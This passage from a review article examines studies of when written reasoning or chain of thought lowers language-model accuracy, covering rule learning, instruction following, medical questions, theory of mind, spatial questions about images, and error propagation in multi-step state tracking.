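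Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model using a chain of thought on these tasks combines two processes. It tries to state the rule explicitly, often incorrectly, and it also matches the new input to the examples implicitly, as it does when answering directly. The implicit matching sometimes produces the right answer despite a wrong rule. It doesn't always do so, because the wrong rule pushes the model toward a wrong answer and the extra text weakens the matching. As evidence, they report that among problems solved with a chain of thought, cases where the stated rule was wrong but a direct answer was right outnumbered cases where the rule was right but a direct answer was wrong, by 7.5 to 1 on List Function and 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN.

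These ratios are weaker evidence than they look. If models rarely state the right rule but often answer correctly without one, the first kind of case will be more common regardless of how the model reasons in the chain. The direct answers also came from separate runs, so they show that the model could have matched the pattern implicitly, not that it did so while reasoning. A stronger test would replace the stated rule with a different one and check whether the answer changes. Still, the Llama example shows that an answer can depart from the rule written just before it, and the distance experiments show that irrelevant text alone can cause some of the loss in accuracy.

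Zheng and colleagues tested three reasoning models on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN. Such models can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another, which should make them better at finding rules. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8 percent, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 answering directly (26.5 percent) and well above DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary written reasoning (12.8 percent). The other two reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, averaged 18.7 and 13.5 percent. All three date from 2024 or early 2025, and later reasoning models are much stronger at grid puzzles of this kind, so these scores don't show how well long reasoning now works on them.

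### Following instructions

Many everyday requests include simple constraints, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that planning a reply in writing usually doesn't help models satisfy them. They tested models on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each that a program can check, and ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another. They scored only the final answer, so a comma in the reasoning did not count as a violation.

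On IFEval, 12 of the 13 models in the published table did worse with written reasoning. Llama 3 8B had the largest loss, from 75.2 to 59.0 percent. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 85.6 to 77.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5 to 79.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, the two strongest models on ComplexBench, hardly changed on IFEval, going from 90.6 to 90.2 and from 85.2 to 84.3 respectively. All the models did worse on ComplexBench with written reasoning, though DeepSeek-V3 lost only 0.1 points.

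The researchers read all the IFEval replies and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench. Reasoning helped with constraints that need care, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content at length and then missed a mechanical constraint, such as a word limit or a ban on capital letters. It also led models to add things nobody had asked for, like an English translation in a reply that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

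Li and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the computation at the current one. Models that had reasoned first gave less attention to the words stating the constraints while writing the answer. This fits the idea that they forget the constraints, though the researchers say only that it might partly explain the losses. Attention weights add up to a fixed total, so a few hundred tokens of reasoning will tend to lower the share for everything in the prompt, including words that have no bearing on the errors.

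On IFEval, models regained much of the accuracy they had lost by reasoning when they reviewed and revised their reasoning and draft answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87.6 percent and DeepSeek-V3 88.3 with this method, both higher than when they answered directly. Qwen2.5 7B scored 74.3 percent, compared with 63.6 when it answered directly. The same method lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide when a model should reason. It recovered most of the lost accuracy, but most models still scored slightly lower on IFEval than if they had never reasoned.

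### Medical questions

A result from medicine is harder to interpret. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. It got 47.6 percent right when answering directly and 41.9 percent with a chain of thought. The chain of thought changed whether the answer was correct on 1,262 questions, turning 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right.

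In one failure, the model correctly recognised organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote. It then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the model absorbed patterns of medical reasoning in training, and that explicit steps replace them with something less reliable.

But whether chain of thought lowers accuracy, and by how much, depends heavily on the prompt. With a barer prompt that asked only for the answer, the model scored 43.0 percent, barely above its score with chain of thought. When the prompt included three worked examples, chain of thought was more accurate, at 40.8 percent against 35.7 percent for direct answers. Reordering the options changed the model's choice on 59 percent of questions, so a new prompt would be expected to change many outcomes too.

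The output limit may account for part of the difference. Replies could contain at most 256 tokens, or about 1,000 characters of English, and a reply without a readable answer counted as wrong. Most failures involved more than 500 characters of reasoning, so the limit may have cut some replies off before the answer. When Sadanandan and Behzadan skipped the written reply and took whichever of the four letters had the highest probability under the model, accuracy rose to 51.8 percent. This suggests that generating and parsing text lost some right answers even without a chain of thought.

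### Letters and palindromes

Language models have difficulty with spelling questions because a token usually covers several letters, so writing a word out letter by letter should help. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on tasks such as counting characters and recognising palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. It ran two of them, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, with thinking mode both on and off.

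Qwen3.6-27B answered 800 palindrome questions, half about English words and half about random strings. Without examples in the prompt, thinking raised its accuracy from 91.9 to 95.5 percent. But thinking lowered its accuracy from 89.9 to 81.9 percent with one example, and from 95.2 to 88.6 percent with four. The statistics for the four-example prompts imply that the model got 55 questions right only without thinking and 2 right only with it, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

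In nearly all the added errors, the model rejected a real palindrome. With four examples, it recognised 91 percent of palindromes without thinking and 77 percent with it, and it almost never accepted a string that wasn't a palindrome. Its replies were all readable, so formatting did not cause the loss. Larni and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with a decision the model can already make well, but that doesn't explain why thinking helped when there were no examples. The examples gave only a question and a bare answer, so they may have changed how the model used its thinking, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

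Gemma4-31B scored about the same in both modes on the four easiest tasks, but it was almost always right on them, so any difference could only have been small. The evidence for a loss on character-level tasks therefore comes from one model on one task, and only when the prompt included examples.

### Beliefs, emotions and intentions

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three benchmarks of this ability. HiToM has stories in which people move objects and deceive one another, with questions nested up to four levels deep (what A thinks B thinks, and so on). ToMATO is about the mental states of people in a conversation, and ToMBench covers a broad range of beliefs, desires and emotions. For Qwen3, the researchers could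 use the same weights with thinking off and then on:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% → 48.1% | 58.6% → 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% → 64.8% | 73.2% → 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% → 72.9% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

Thinking helped both models on ToMBench and hurt both on ToMATO. On HiToM, it hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one. Comparisons between different models were also mixed. On HiToM, DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.5 points below DeepSeek-V3, while o3 scored 14 points above GPT-4o.

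The losses on HiToM probably don't show that written reasoning is bad for such stories, because replies may have run out of room before reaching an answer. Gong and colleagues capped replies at 2,048 tokens wherever they could set a limit, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about where a 2,048-token reply would end. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6 percent, well above its score in either ordinary mode. They take this as evidence that prolonged thinking leads models astray, but cut-off replies would produce the same pattern.

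The answer options also affected accuracy. HiToM lists up to 15 possible places for an object, and in the transcripts, reasoning models searched the list for a plausible match instead of following the story. Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55.7 to 48.1 percent with the list, but raised it from 51.0 to 62.9 percent when the list was removed. A simple instruction to reason step by step also helped models that were not in thinking mode, raising DeepSeek-V3 from 66.5 to 72.3 percent.

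ToMATO is better evidence of a loss, because the non-reasoning model scored higher in every comparison within a family. But GPT-4o beat o3 by only half a point, and Qwen3-8B did almost as well with limited thinking as with none. It scored 70.0 percent when the researchers ended its thinking after it had written "wait" too many times, compared with 70.5 percent without thinking. Moderate reasoning seems to make little difference on these questions.

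*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) tested similar abilities on real arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The model read someone's opinion and a reply to it, then predicted the person's resulting belief, emotion and intention, choosing from four options for each. It also judged which of two replies had changed the person's mind. The researchers ran three sizes of Qwen3.5 with thinking off and on.

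Thinking lowered accuracy on questions about beliefs at all three model sizes, by 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 points from smallest to largest. With 400 questions, that is only six to ten answers per model. On emotions, thinking raised the largest model's accuracy (397 billion parameters) from 41.0 to 48.8 percent. The medium model gained 5.5 points on emotions but lost 7.3 on intentions. Zamani and colleagues propose that beliefs are explicit in the text, so reasoning only adds complexity, whereas emotions need more careful interpretation. They proposed this after seeing the results, and the belief losses alone are too small to support it.

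### Do the losses persist in newer models?

If thinking does widespread harm, that harm should show up on easy questions, where a model has little to gain from thinking. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,327 simple general questions from 72 subjects and 133 easy mathematics problems. It includes a general question only if Llama 4 Maverick, which has no thinking mode, answered it correctly in all eight attempts. This selection favours questions that need no thinking.

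Thinking raised accuracy in the models where it could be switched on or off. Qwen3-1.7B went from 89.0 to 93.8 percent, Qwen3-8B from 95.9 to 98.1, Qwen3-235B from 96.9 to 98.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 97.4 to 99.3. Aggarwal and colleagues still say these models overthink, because the models spent hundreds or even thousands of tokens on questions like how many centimetres make a metre. The benchmark's main score withholds credit for long thinking, which lowers Qwen3-8B's score from 95.8 to 16.3 even though its answers are no less accurate.

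Accuracy improved much more on the hard problems in the same benchmark, where Qwen3-235B rose from 18.9 to 55.5 percent. Part of that gain comes from how Aggarwal and colleagues chose the problems, since they selected most of them because a small thinking model beat a large non-thinking one. The results on the easy questions are also limited, because the researchers counted only tokens inside the thinking block, and a model with thinking off could still have written some working in its reply.

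Among models that can answer with or without thinking, consistent losses from thinking are hard to find, and most are small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.4 points lower on IFEval and 0.8 points lower on ComplexBench with thinking on. With four examples in the prompt, thinking more than doubled Qwen3.6-27B's errors on palindromes, but its accuracy was so high that this was a drop of only a few points. Accuracy on the pattern-learning tasks was far from perfect, but the losses there come from older models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to. None of these studies compared thinking on and off in any of the strongest closed models of 2026, so we don't know whether such models still lose accuracy on these tasks.

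Changing the prompt often removes or reverses the accuracy loss from writing out steps. This happened with a round of review for several models on IFEval, with worked examples for MedGemma, and with the options removed for Qwen3-8B on HiToM. The loss was harder to remove in pattern learning. ReAct, tree-of-thought prompting and moving the reasoning elsewhere all failed to restore the accuracy of a direct answer, and better instructions only partly helped GPT-4o with artificial grammars. Pattern learning remains the strongest case for answering directly, at least for models without long reasoning.

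### What the losing tasks have in common

Like artificial grammars, most of the tasks where reasoning repeatedly lowered accuracy need few steps that depend on earlier ones. For example, a model can satisfy a ban on commas and a minimum length independently. HiToM does need dependent steps, because the model has to update who knows what after each move, and on that task a larger model or a better prompt made reasoning more accurate than answering directly. This pattern has exceptions, since some grid puzzles and list functions combine several operations.

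A chain of thought helps little when a task doesn't need serial steps, but it does harm only when the text interferes with something the model could otherwise use. In pattern learning, the right rule is hard to find and put into words, so the model writes down a wrong one. In instruction following, a long plan buries a short constraint. The easy questions in OptimalThinkingBench also need few steps, but they have no hidden rule to misstate or constraint to lose, and thinking about them used extra tokens without lowering accuracy.

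## Why can describing an image lower accuracy on questions about it?

A model that accepts images can tell from the picture which of two overlapping shapes is in front. If it describes the scene first, it can base its answer on the description instead, and then a wrong description leads to a wrong answer. This is probably how written comparisons lowered accuracy when models matched faces. The effect is easier to examine with spatial questions, because a sentence like "the circle is in front of the square" is either true or false.

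### How the picture reaches the answer

A vision-language model combines a language model with an image encoder, a network that turns patches of an image into activations. Most such systems convert the image into tokens before the language model processes it (Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). The image tokens are then in the context next to the question, and the model can draw on them at every later position.

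When the model answers directly, it has only the image and the question to draw on. If it describes the image first, it can still use the image, but it can also draw on the description, which gives one interpretation of the image in words much like those of the question. Xie and Alanwar call language a lossy compression of sensory input. For example, "in front of" gives the order of two shapes but leaves out the overlapping edges that reveal it.

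Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested how this affects accuracy in 15 open-weight models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and six closed ones. Every question had two options. To get a direct answer from an open model, Zhang took the option letter with the higher probability right after the question. To test written reasoning, Zhang let the model write up to 512 tokens first and then picked the letter the same way, so unreadable answers could not lower accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of eight models on 2,850 questions about photographs and drawn shapes.

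| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 87.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9% | 82.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.3% | 71.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.4% | 67.2% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 74.5% | 72.8% |

All the differences except Molmo's are statistically significant. However, much of the loss comes from 500 drawn scenes of overlapping shapes. Without them, only three models lose significantly and one gains. On a separate set of 767 questions about natural images, accuracy changed by between −3.1 and +1.3 points for the seven models without a thinking mode, and none of these changes was significant. These figures average over larger effects on particular types of question. Written reasoning lowered accuracy by about 7 points on questions about which of two marked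 points is closer, and raised it by about 9 on questions about which object is higher.

Extra tokens alone did not cause the losses. When Zhang replaced the reasoning with irrelevant prose of the same length and asked for the answer in a new turn, every model scored within 2.3 points of its accuracy when answering directly. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points, so the losses were not simply due to the image being too far back in the context.

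### Keeping the text and swapping the picture

Zhang tested whether the answer still depends on the image after a description by keeping the description fixed and changing the image. Each drawn scene had a second version with the two shapes swapped, which reversed the correct answer. The model first wrote its reasoning about the original scene. Zhang deleted the concluding sentence that gave the answer, so the model couldn't just copy it, and then asked for an answer with either the original or the swapped image above the same text.

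The score is how often the model gives the original scene's correct answer when it sees the original, minus how often it gives that answer when it sees the twin. A model whose answers always match the picture scores 100, and one that ignores the picture scores 0. Seven open models scored between 3 and 77 without any written text, and between 2 and 9 with their own descriptions held fixed.

Some models' low direct scores show that they barely used the overlap in these drawings, so their scores could not fall much further. The results for photographs are clearer. Zhang mirrored 151 photographs, which swaps left and right, and the average score fell from 69.6 without text to 3.4 with it. For photographs with cut-out objects pasted on in one order or the other, the average fell from 20.5 to 3.0.

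Some of this dependence on the text came from conclusions that the first round of deletions had missed. When Zhang applied a stricter deletion, Qwen3-VL-32B's score on the drawn twins rose from 0.1 to 24.2 and Molmo's from 8.9 to 15.9. Both models still scored far lower than they did without text (92.8 and 76.5).

These models followed their own text even when it was wrong. In the test with mirrored photographs, they had written 125 false relations about the originals, and they never used the image to correct one. Xie and Alanwar found a similar bias towards text when they gave six vision-language models images and text that disagreed. The models gave more weight to the more reliable source, though less than an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text.

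When Zhang replaced each model's first claim about the shapes with a true one and let the model continue, five of the six models scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered directly. Deleting the claim did not help, because the models then made new errors.

### False relations and wrong conclusions

A model can make a mistake when it writes the relation or when it turns that relation into an answer. To count the two kinds of mistake, Zhang collected 3,014 cases from the drawn scenes where one of the seven models was right when it answered directly but wrong after reasoning. Two language models then identified the last relation stated before each conclusion.

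Of the 3,014 answers that writing turned from right to wrong, 57 percent followed a false relation. In 24 percent, the relation was true but the model drew the wrong answer from it. In the remaining 20 percent, the model stated no relation (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Writing also turned 2,502 wrong answers into right ones on the same scenes, three quarters of them after a true relation, so the net loss was 512 answers.

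The mix of errors varied by model: 96 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's losses followed a false relation, while 61 percent of Molmo's followed a true one. After a true relation, the models drew wrong conclusions mainly when the question reversed the relation's wording. They were wrong on 29.5 percent of reversed questions and 2.4 percent of questions that repeated the relation. If a model has written "F is in front of K", it can answer "Is F in front of K?" by repeating it, but "Is K behind F?" requires an inference.

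### When writing corrects a shortcut

Direct answers can also misread the image. Many models treat whichever object is lower in the picture as closer. That often works in photographs taken from eye level, where the ground nearest the camera is at the bottom, but an object's height in the picture does not show which of two overlapping shapes covers the other.

Zhang therefore drew scenes in which neither height nor size predicted which shape was in front. When answering directly, four of the seven models chose the lower shape on 85 to 96 percent of questions. Written reasoning weakened this tendency in all 13 open models that Zhang tested on these scenes, and several became more accurate. InternVL3-8B rose from 63.7 to 68.4 percent, and InternVL3.5-38B gained 11.6 points from 64.2 percent.

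Models that already read the overlap well had less to gain. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 96.3 to 90.3 percent on the same scenes, and Molmo fell from 88.2 to 75.1 percent. MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking were exceptions. These two reasoning models partly read the overlap but still relied on height, and they gained 5.7 and 8.2 points in thinking mode.

The largest losses came from an older set of drawings in which the front shape was always bigger, where five of the seven models lost between 8 and 26 points. A model could do well on these drawings by picking the larger shape, and Zhang argues that writing made the models rely less on this cue. These losses show that writing changes which cues a model uses, but they are a poor guide to how much it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

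### An accounting rule

Because the answer mostly follows the written relation, Zhang can split the effect of writing into two parts. Let *D* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly when it answers directly, *W* the share on which it writes a true relation, and *C* its accuracy after writing. For questions on which it writes a relation,

*C* − *D* = (*W* − *D*) + *A*.

Here *A* is the share of questions on which the model writes a false relation but answers correctly, minus the share on which it writes a true relation but answers wrongly. Writing the relation improves accuracy if the relations are more accurate than the direct answers by more than the accuracy lost in going from relation to answer. The following example uses invented numbers for two models that each answer 100 questions.

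| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right when answering directly | 80 | 60 |
| True relations written | 72 | 75 |
| True relation, wrong answer | 5 | 5 |
| False relation, right answer | 2 | 2 |
| Right after writing | 69 | 72 |
| Change | −11 | +12 |

Model 1 loses 8 correct answers because the relations it describes are less accurate than its direct answers, and it loses 3 more when it answers from those relations. Model 2 also loses 3 in that step, but it gains 15 because its relations are more accurate than its direct answers.

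On the scenes with balanced height and size, when Molmo stated a relation, it was true 93 percent of the time, while its direct answers to the same questions were correct 88 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy still fell by 13 points when it described the image first, because it drew so many wrong conclusions.

On questions about depth in photographs, models made few errors in drawing conclusions from what they had written, and the difference *W* − *D* alone predicted the change in accuracy to within 1.3 points on average. The written relation was less accurate than the direct answer in 11 of the 13 pairings of a model with a benchmark. The close prediction is unsurprising, because when the answer follows the text, the change in accuracy is nearly *W* − *D* by definition. Calculating *W* also requires knowing which written relations are true, so the rule can explain a loss afterward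 but can't help a user decide whether to ask for a description of a new picture.

### Larger and newer models

Large models can lose accuracy too. In the Qwen3-VL family, writing made models with 2 to 32 billion parameters worse at telling the drawn twins apart. On the balanced scenes, InternVL3.5-38B gained accuracy while Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost 5.6 points. This difference is consistent with how accurately each model wrote the relation.

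Zhang found no significant loss of accuracy from visible reasoning in six closed models from 2026, even on scenes with blur, low contrast and thin overlaps. The models could reason in hidden text before replying, so the comparison was not strictly with a direct answer. Zhang could switch hidden reasoning off completely in two of the models. Switching it on made Qwen3.8-Max slightly worse at judging the difficult scenes and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash slightly better.

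Zhang also swapped the image while keeping each closed model's own text fixed. On the difficult scenes, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new image, scoring 74 to 92, while Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed the text, scoring 1 to 4. But Zhang had set the second group not to reason before the final answer, whereas Claude always did and GPT-6 Astra nearly always did on these scenes. This extra reasoning may have led the first group to check the image again. Even so, on the 17 questions where Claude had described the original scene wrongly, it generally kept the wrong answer when it saw that scene again.

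### Other spatial benchmarks

*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models on 13 existing benchmarks. Prompting ordinary vision-language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to reason lowered their accuracy by about 3 percent on average. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.7 percent without reasoning and 59.7 percent with it, though reasoning helped it slightly on two of the benchmarks.

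Six of eight reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, but by less than two points. A seventh, GThinker, scored 23 points lower with that prompt because it produced malformed replies, so the drop is weak evidence about its ability to interpret images. Reasoning lowered the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano by 0.7 and 1.2 points and raised those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini by half a point or less.

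The difference was much larger in a test with no picture to describe. Kancheti and colleagues replaced each image with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose this option 76 percent of the time when it answered directly and 43 percent when it reasoned. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, the reasoning model ViGoRL described a cave entrance at the bottom of the blank image and gave coordinates for it.

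### Training models to think about pictures

If models describe images badly because nobody has trained them to do it well, reinforcement learning might help. In this kind of training, a model samples several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the highest-scoring replies more likely. In *Perception-R1*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on four visual tasks, with and without written thinking, and the versions without it did better on all four. On locating an object from a description, the model scored 86.8 percent before training, 89.1 after training without thinking and 75.1 after training with it. Both kinds of training raised the counting score, from 50.5 to 75.6 without thinking and to 72.8 with it.

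*To Think or Not To Think* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments on two sizes of Qwen2-VL, including some on tasks that need more than perception. Each cell gives two accuracies, the first after training without thinking and the second after training with it.

| Test | 2 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial questions) | 76.8% → 70.4% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
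| PuzzleVQA (visual patterns) | 70.9% → 52.5% | 80.7% → 66.6% |
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 48.8% → 44.9% | 59.1% → 64.6% |
| MathVision (harder mathematics) | 13.5% → 16.5% | 18.1% → 21.7% |

Thinking helped the larger model with mathematics, where it had to read the figure and then calculate. It also raised that model's accuracy on the depth questions in CVBench from 83.8 to 87.3 percent, so it doesn't always harm perception. The smaller model often wrote reasoning that contributed nothing to its answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also found in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* that rewarding a model for thinking more can help on complicated visual tasks and hurt on simple ones.

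These comparisons involve models with different training, so they don't isolate the effect of the text written before an answer. Li and colleagues separated the effects of training and writing by giving an empty thinking block to models trained to think. Accuracy rose on the spatial questions and puzzles, but stayed well below that of models trained without thinking. Writing before answering therefore caused part of the loss in accuracy, and being trained to do so caused the rest.

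They also found replies in which the final answer contradicted the thinking before it, most often on reasoning tasks such as puzzles. In those replies, the final answer was right much more often than the one in the thinking. This seems to conflict with Zhang's finding that answers follow the written relation. It suggests that the text affects the answer less when the reasoning is less direct than a single statement about two objects.

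Training can also make a model check the picture after writing. Zhang fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on drawn scenes paired with its own descriptions, training it to choose the answer letter that matched the image. With its old descriptions held fixed, its score on the mirrored photographs rose from 1.3 to 90.7, and its 3-point loss from written reasoning on the main set of questions almost disappeared. Direct accuracy on a large pool of natural images also rose, from 81.3 to 84.4 percent. Zhang tried this on only one model, and the training included the same kind of left-right question as the photographs, so it's unclear how far the improvement extends to other spatial questions.

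## What happens after a model writes a wrong state?

When a model describes an image wrongly, its answer usually follows the description. A long chain of thought creates more opportunities for this kind of failure, because the model builds each state on the one it wrote before. A mistake in the third line can affect any later line and the answer.

A wrong state can lead to later errors in two ways. In a copied error, the model carries out every later step correctly but starts from the wrong state. In self-conditioning, the model's own mistakes in the context make new mistakes more likely. The two effects need different remedies, but most accuracy scores don't separate them.

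### One mistake in the boxes

The four-box example shows the difference. The swaps are again boxes 1 and 3, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 4. Each cell lists the letters in boxes 1 to 4.

| Step | Correct | One mistake, then copied | A second mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap 1 and 3 | C B A D | C D A B (wrong) | C D A B (wrong) |
| Swap 2 and 3 | C A B D | C A D B | C A D B |
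| Swap 1 and 4 | D A B C | B A D C | B D A C (wrong again) |

In the third column, the model mixes up B and D in the first swap. It performs the other two swaps correctly, but B and D are still in each other's places at the end. Correct swaps can never undo such a mistake, because two different arrangements stay different when they go through the same swaps. In the last column, the model makes a new mistake in the final swap, which should have turned the line above into B A D C.

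The third and last columns both contain three wrong arrangements, so counting wrong lines can't tell them apart. A researcher has to check whether each line follows from the one above it, which shows one mistake in the third column and two in the last. A single trace still can't show self-conditioning, because the second mistake might have happened anyway. Showing that earlier mistakes raise the error rate takes many runs with different numbers of earlier mistakes.

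### Replacing one line of the working

Xin's test with a replaced arrangement measures copying directly, because the false line is always the last one before the model continues. The experiment used 1,800 problems, with 300 at each of six lengths from 2 to 24 swaps. It tested 25 open-weight models, including a compressed copy of one of them. Xin kept Qwen3's thinking mode off. The table shows how often each model's later lines and answer followed from the false arrangement, and how often it solved the longest problems when its working was left unaltered. All the models in the table had further training after pretraining.

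| Model | Followed the false line | Right after 24 swaps, no tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.4% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26.7% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5% | 42.0% |

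The base version of Qwen3-14B, which has had only pretraining, followed the false line 97 percent of the time. No model returned to the correct arrangements in more than 6 percent of runs. At most 2 percent of final answers contradicted the last line the model had written.

To follow a false line, a model has to perform the remaining swaps correctly, and the smallest models could not, so the low figures for small models are not evidence that they detected the error. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B followed the false line in 16 percent of runs, repaired it in 4 percent, and wrote a different wrong sequence in 77 percent. Across all 25 models, the rate of following the false line had a correlation of 0.99 with the accuracy of the model's own steps.

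Xin argues that size matters beyond this, because larger models still followed the false line more often on problems where the model's own steps had been right up to that point. On these problems, Qwen3-0.6B followed it 44 percent of the time and Qwen3-14B 99.6 percent. But this check covers only the steps before the replaced line. A small model can get those right and then fail on the later swaps, so part of the remaining difference may still be due to ability.

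### Copying is also what makes the method work

Without written steps, Qwen3-14B could only guess on problems with four or more swaps, but with them it solved nearly all the problems with 24 swaps, so these figures are not evidence against writing steps down. The model did this by treating each written line as correct, and a model that works this way will also accept a false line.

The tampering experiment measures what a model does after a wrong line, not how often it writes one. Qwen3-14B's own steps were correct up to the replacement in 99.9 percent of runs, so it rarely had an error of its own to copy. Weaker models often made such errors. With written steps, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B solved only 3 percent of the 24-swap problems, no better than guessing. Writing the steps didn't lower its accuracy, because it would also have been guessing if it had answered directly.

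### Errors that the question can expose

Other work seems to contradict the finding that larger models follow false lines more than smaller ones do. Xin cites a 2026 study by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, who inserted errors into mathematical chains of thought for 13 models. The larger models lost much less accuracy.

Xin attributes the difference to what a model can check. An error in a mathematical chain usually conflicts with numbers that are still in the question. If a shop has 40 apples and sells 15, but the chain gives the remainder as 35, a capable model can redo the subtraction and find the mistake. In the box task, the false arrangement is a legal one, so nothing about the line looks wrong. According to Xin, the model could recover only by silently redoing every swap from the start.

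The difficulty of recomputing the arrangement is only part of the explanation. Xin replaced only one arrangement, so the line above it normally still holds a correct one, and the model could recover by working through just two swaps from there. Qwen3-14B solved 58 percent of two-swap problems with no written steps, so it should have been able to recover fairly often, yet it almost never did. The model also does not check the latest line against the one before it.

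The prompt may have discouraged the model from correcting its errors. The three worked examples in the prompt contained only swaps and arrangements, with no corrections, and the required format left no room to point out a mistake. A reasoning model that can stop and recheck a line might repair more of these errors, but Xin did not test one and mentions this among the study's limits.

### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

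Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by having models repeat a very easy task that requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the prompt. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and writes only the new total.

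All but the two smallest models, each with 4 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were also nearly perfect, over many turns, at looking up numbers without adding them and at adding pairs of numbers without keeping a total, but they began to make mistakes when they also had to maintain a state.

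Sinha and colleagues scored each new total against the model's own previous total, so a copied error did not count as a new mistake. The share of correct updates still fell as the conversation went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the context or the growing number of wrong totals in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

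Both the length of the history and the errors in it lowered accuracy. Even when the history was entirely correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose.

The larger models DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they too became less accurate as the researchers put more errors into it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same tendency that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context, and after a long run of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. The researchers also link the effect to earlier evidence that hallucinations snowball.

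Self-correction probably explains little of the decline. If a model noticed its errors and went back to the true total, the scoring rule would count that answer as a mistake because it would not follow from the previous total. But to recover the true total at turn 100, a model would have to add a hundred numbers without writing anything down. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add several numbers in one turn without writing out intermediate steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six.

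### Thinking, checking and forgetting

The Qwen3 models with thinking mode on did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for getting the task right, which may weaken their tendency to continue patterns in the context. The software also removes the thinking from earlier turns, so the context contains less of the model's earlier text.

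The researchers read some of the thinking and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. If the models added up all the words again in each turn, they would also avoid copying errors. But this is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule, under which a model that ignored a false total and gave the true one should have scored badly. The result is good evidence that wrong answers in the history did not disturb these models, but weaker evidence of how the models avoided being disturbed.

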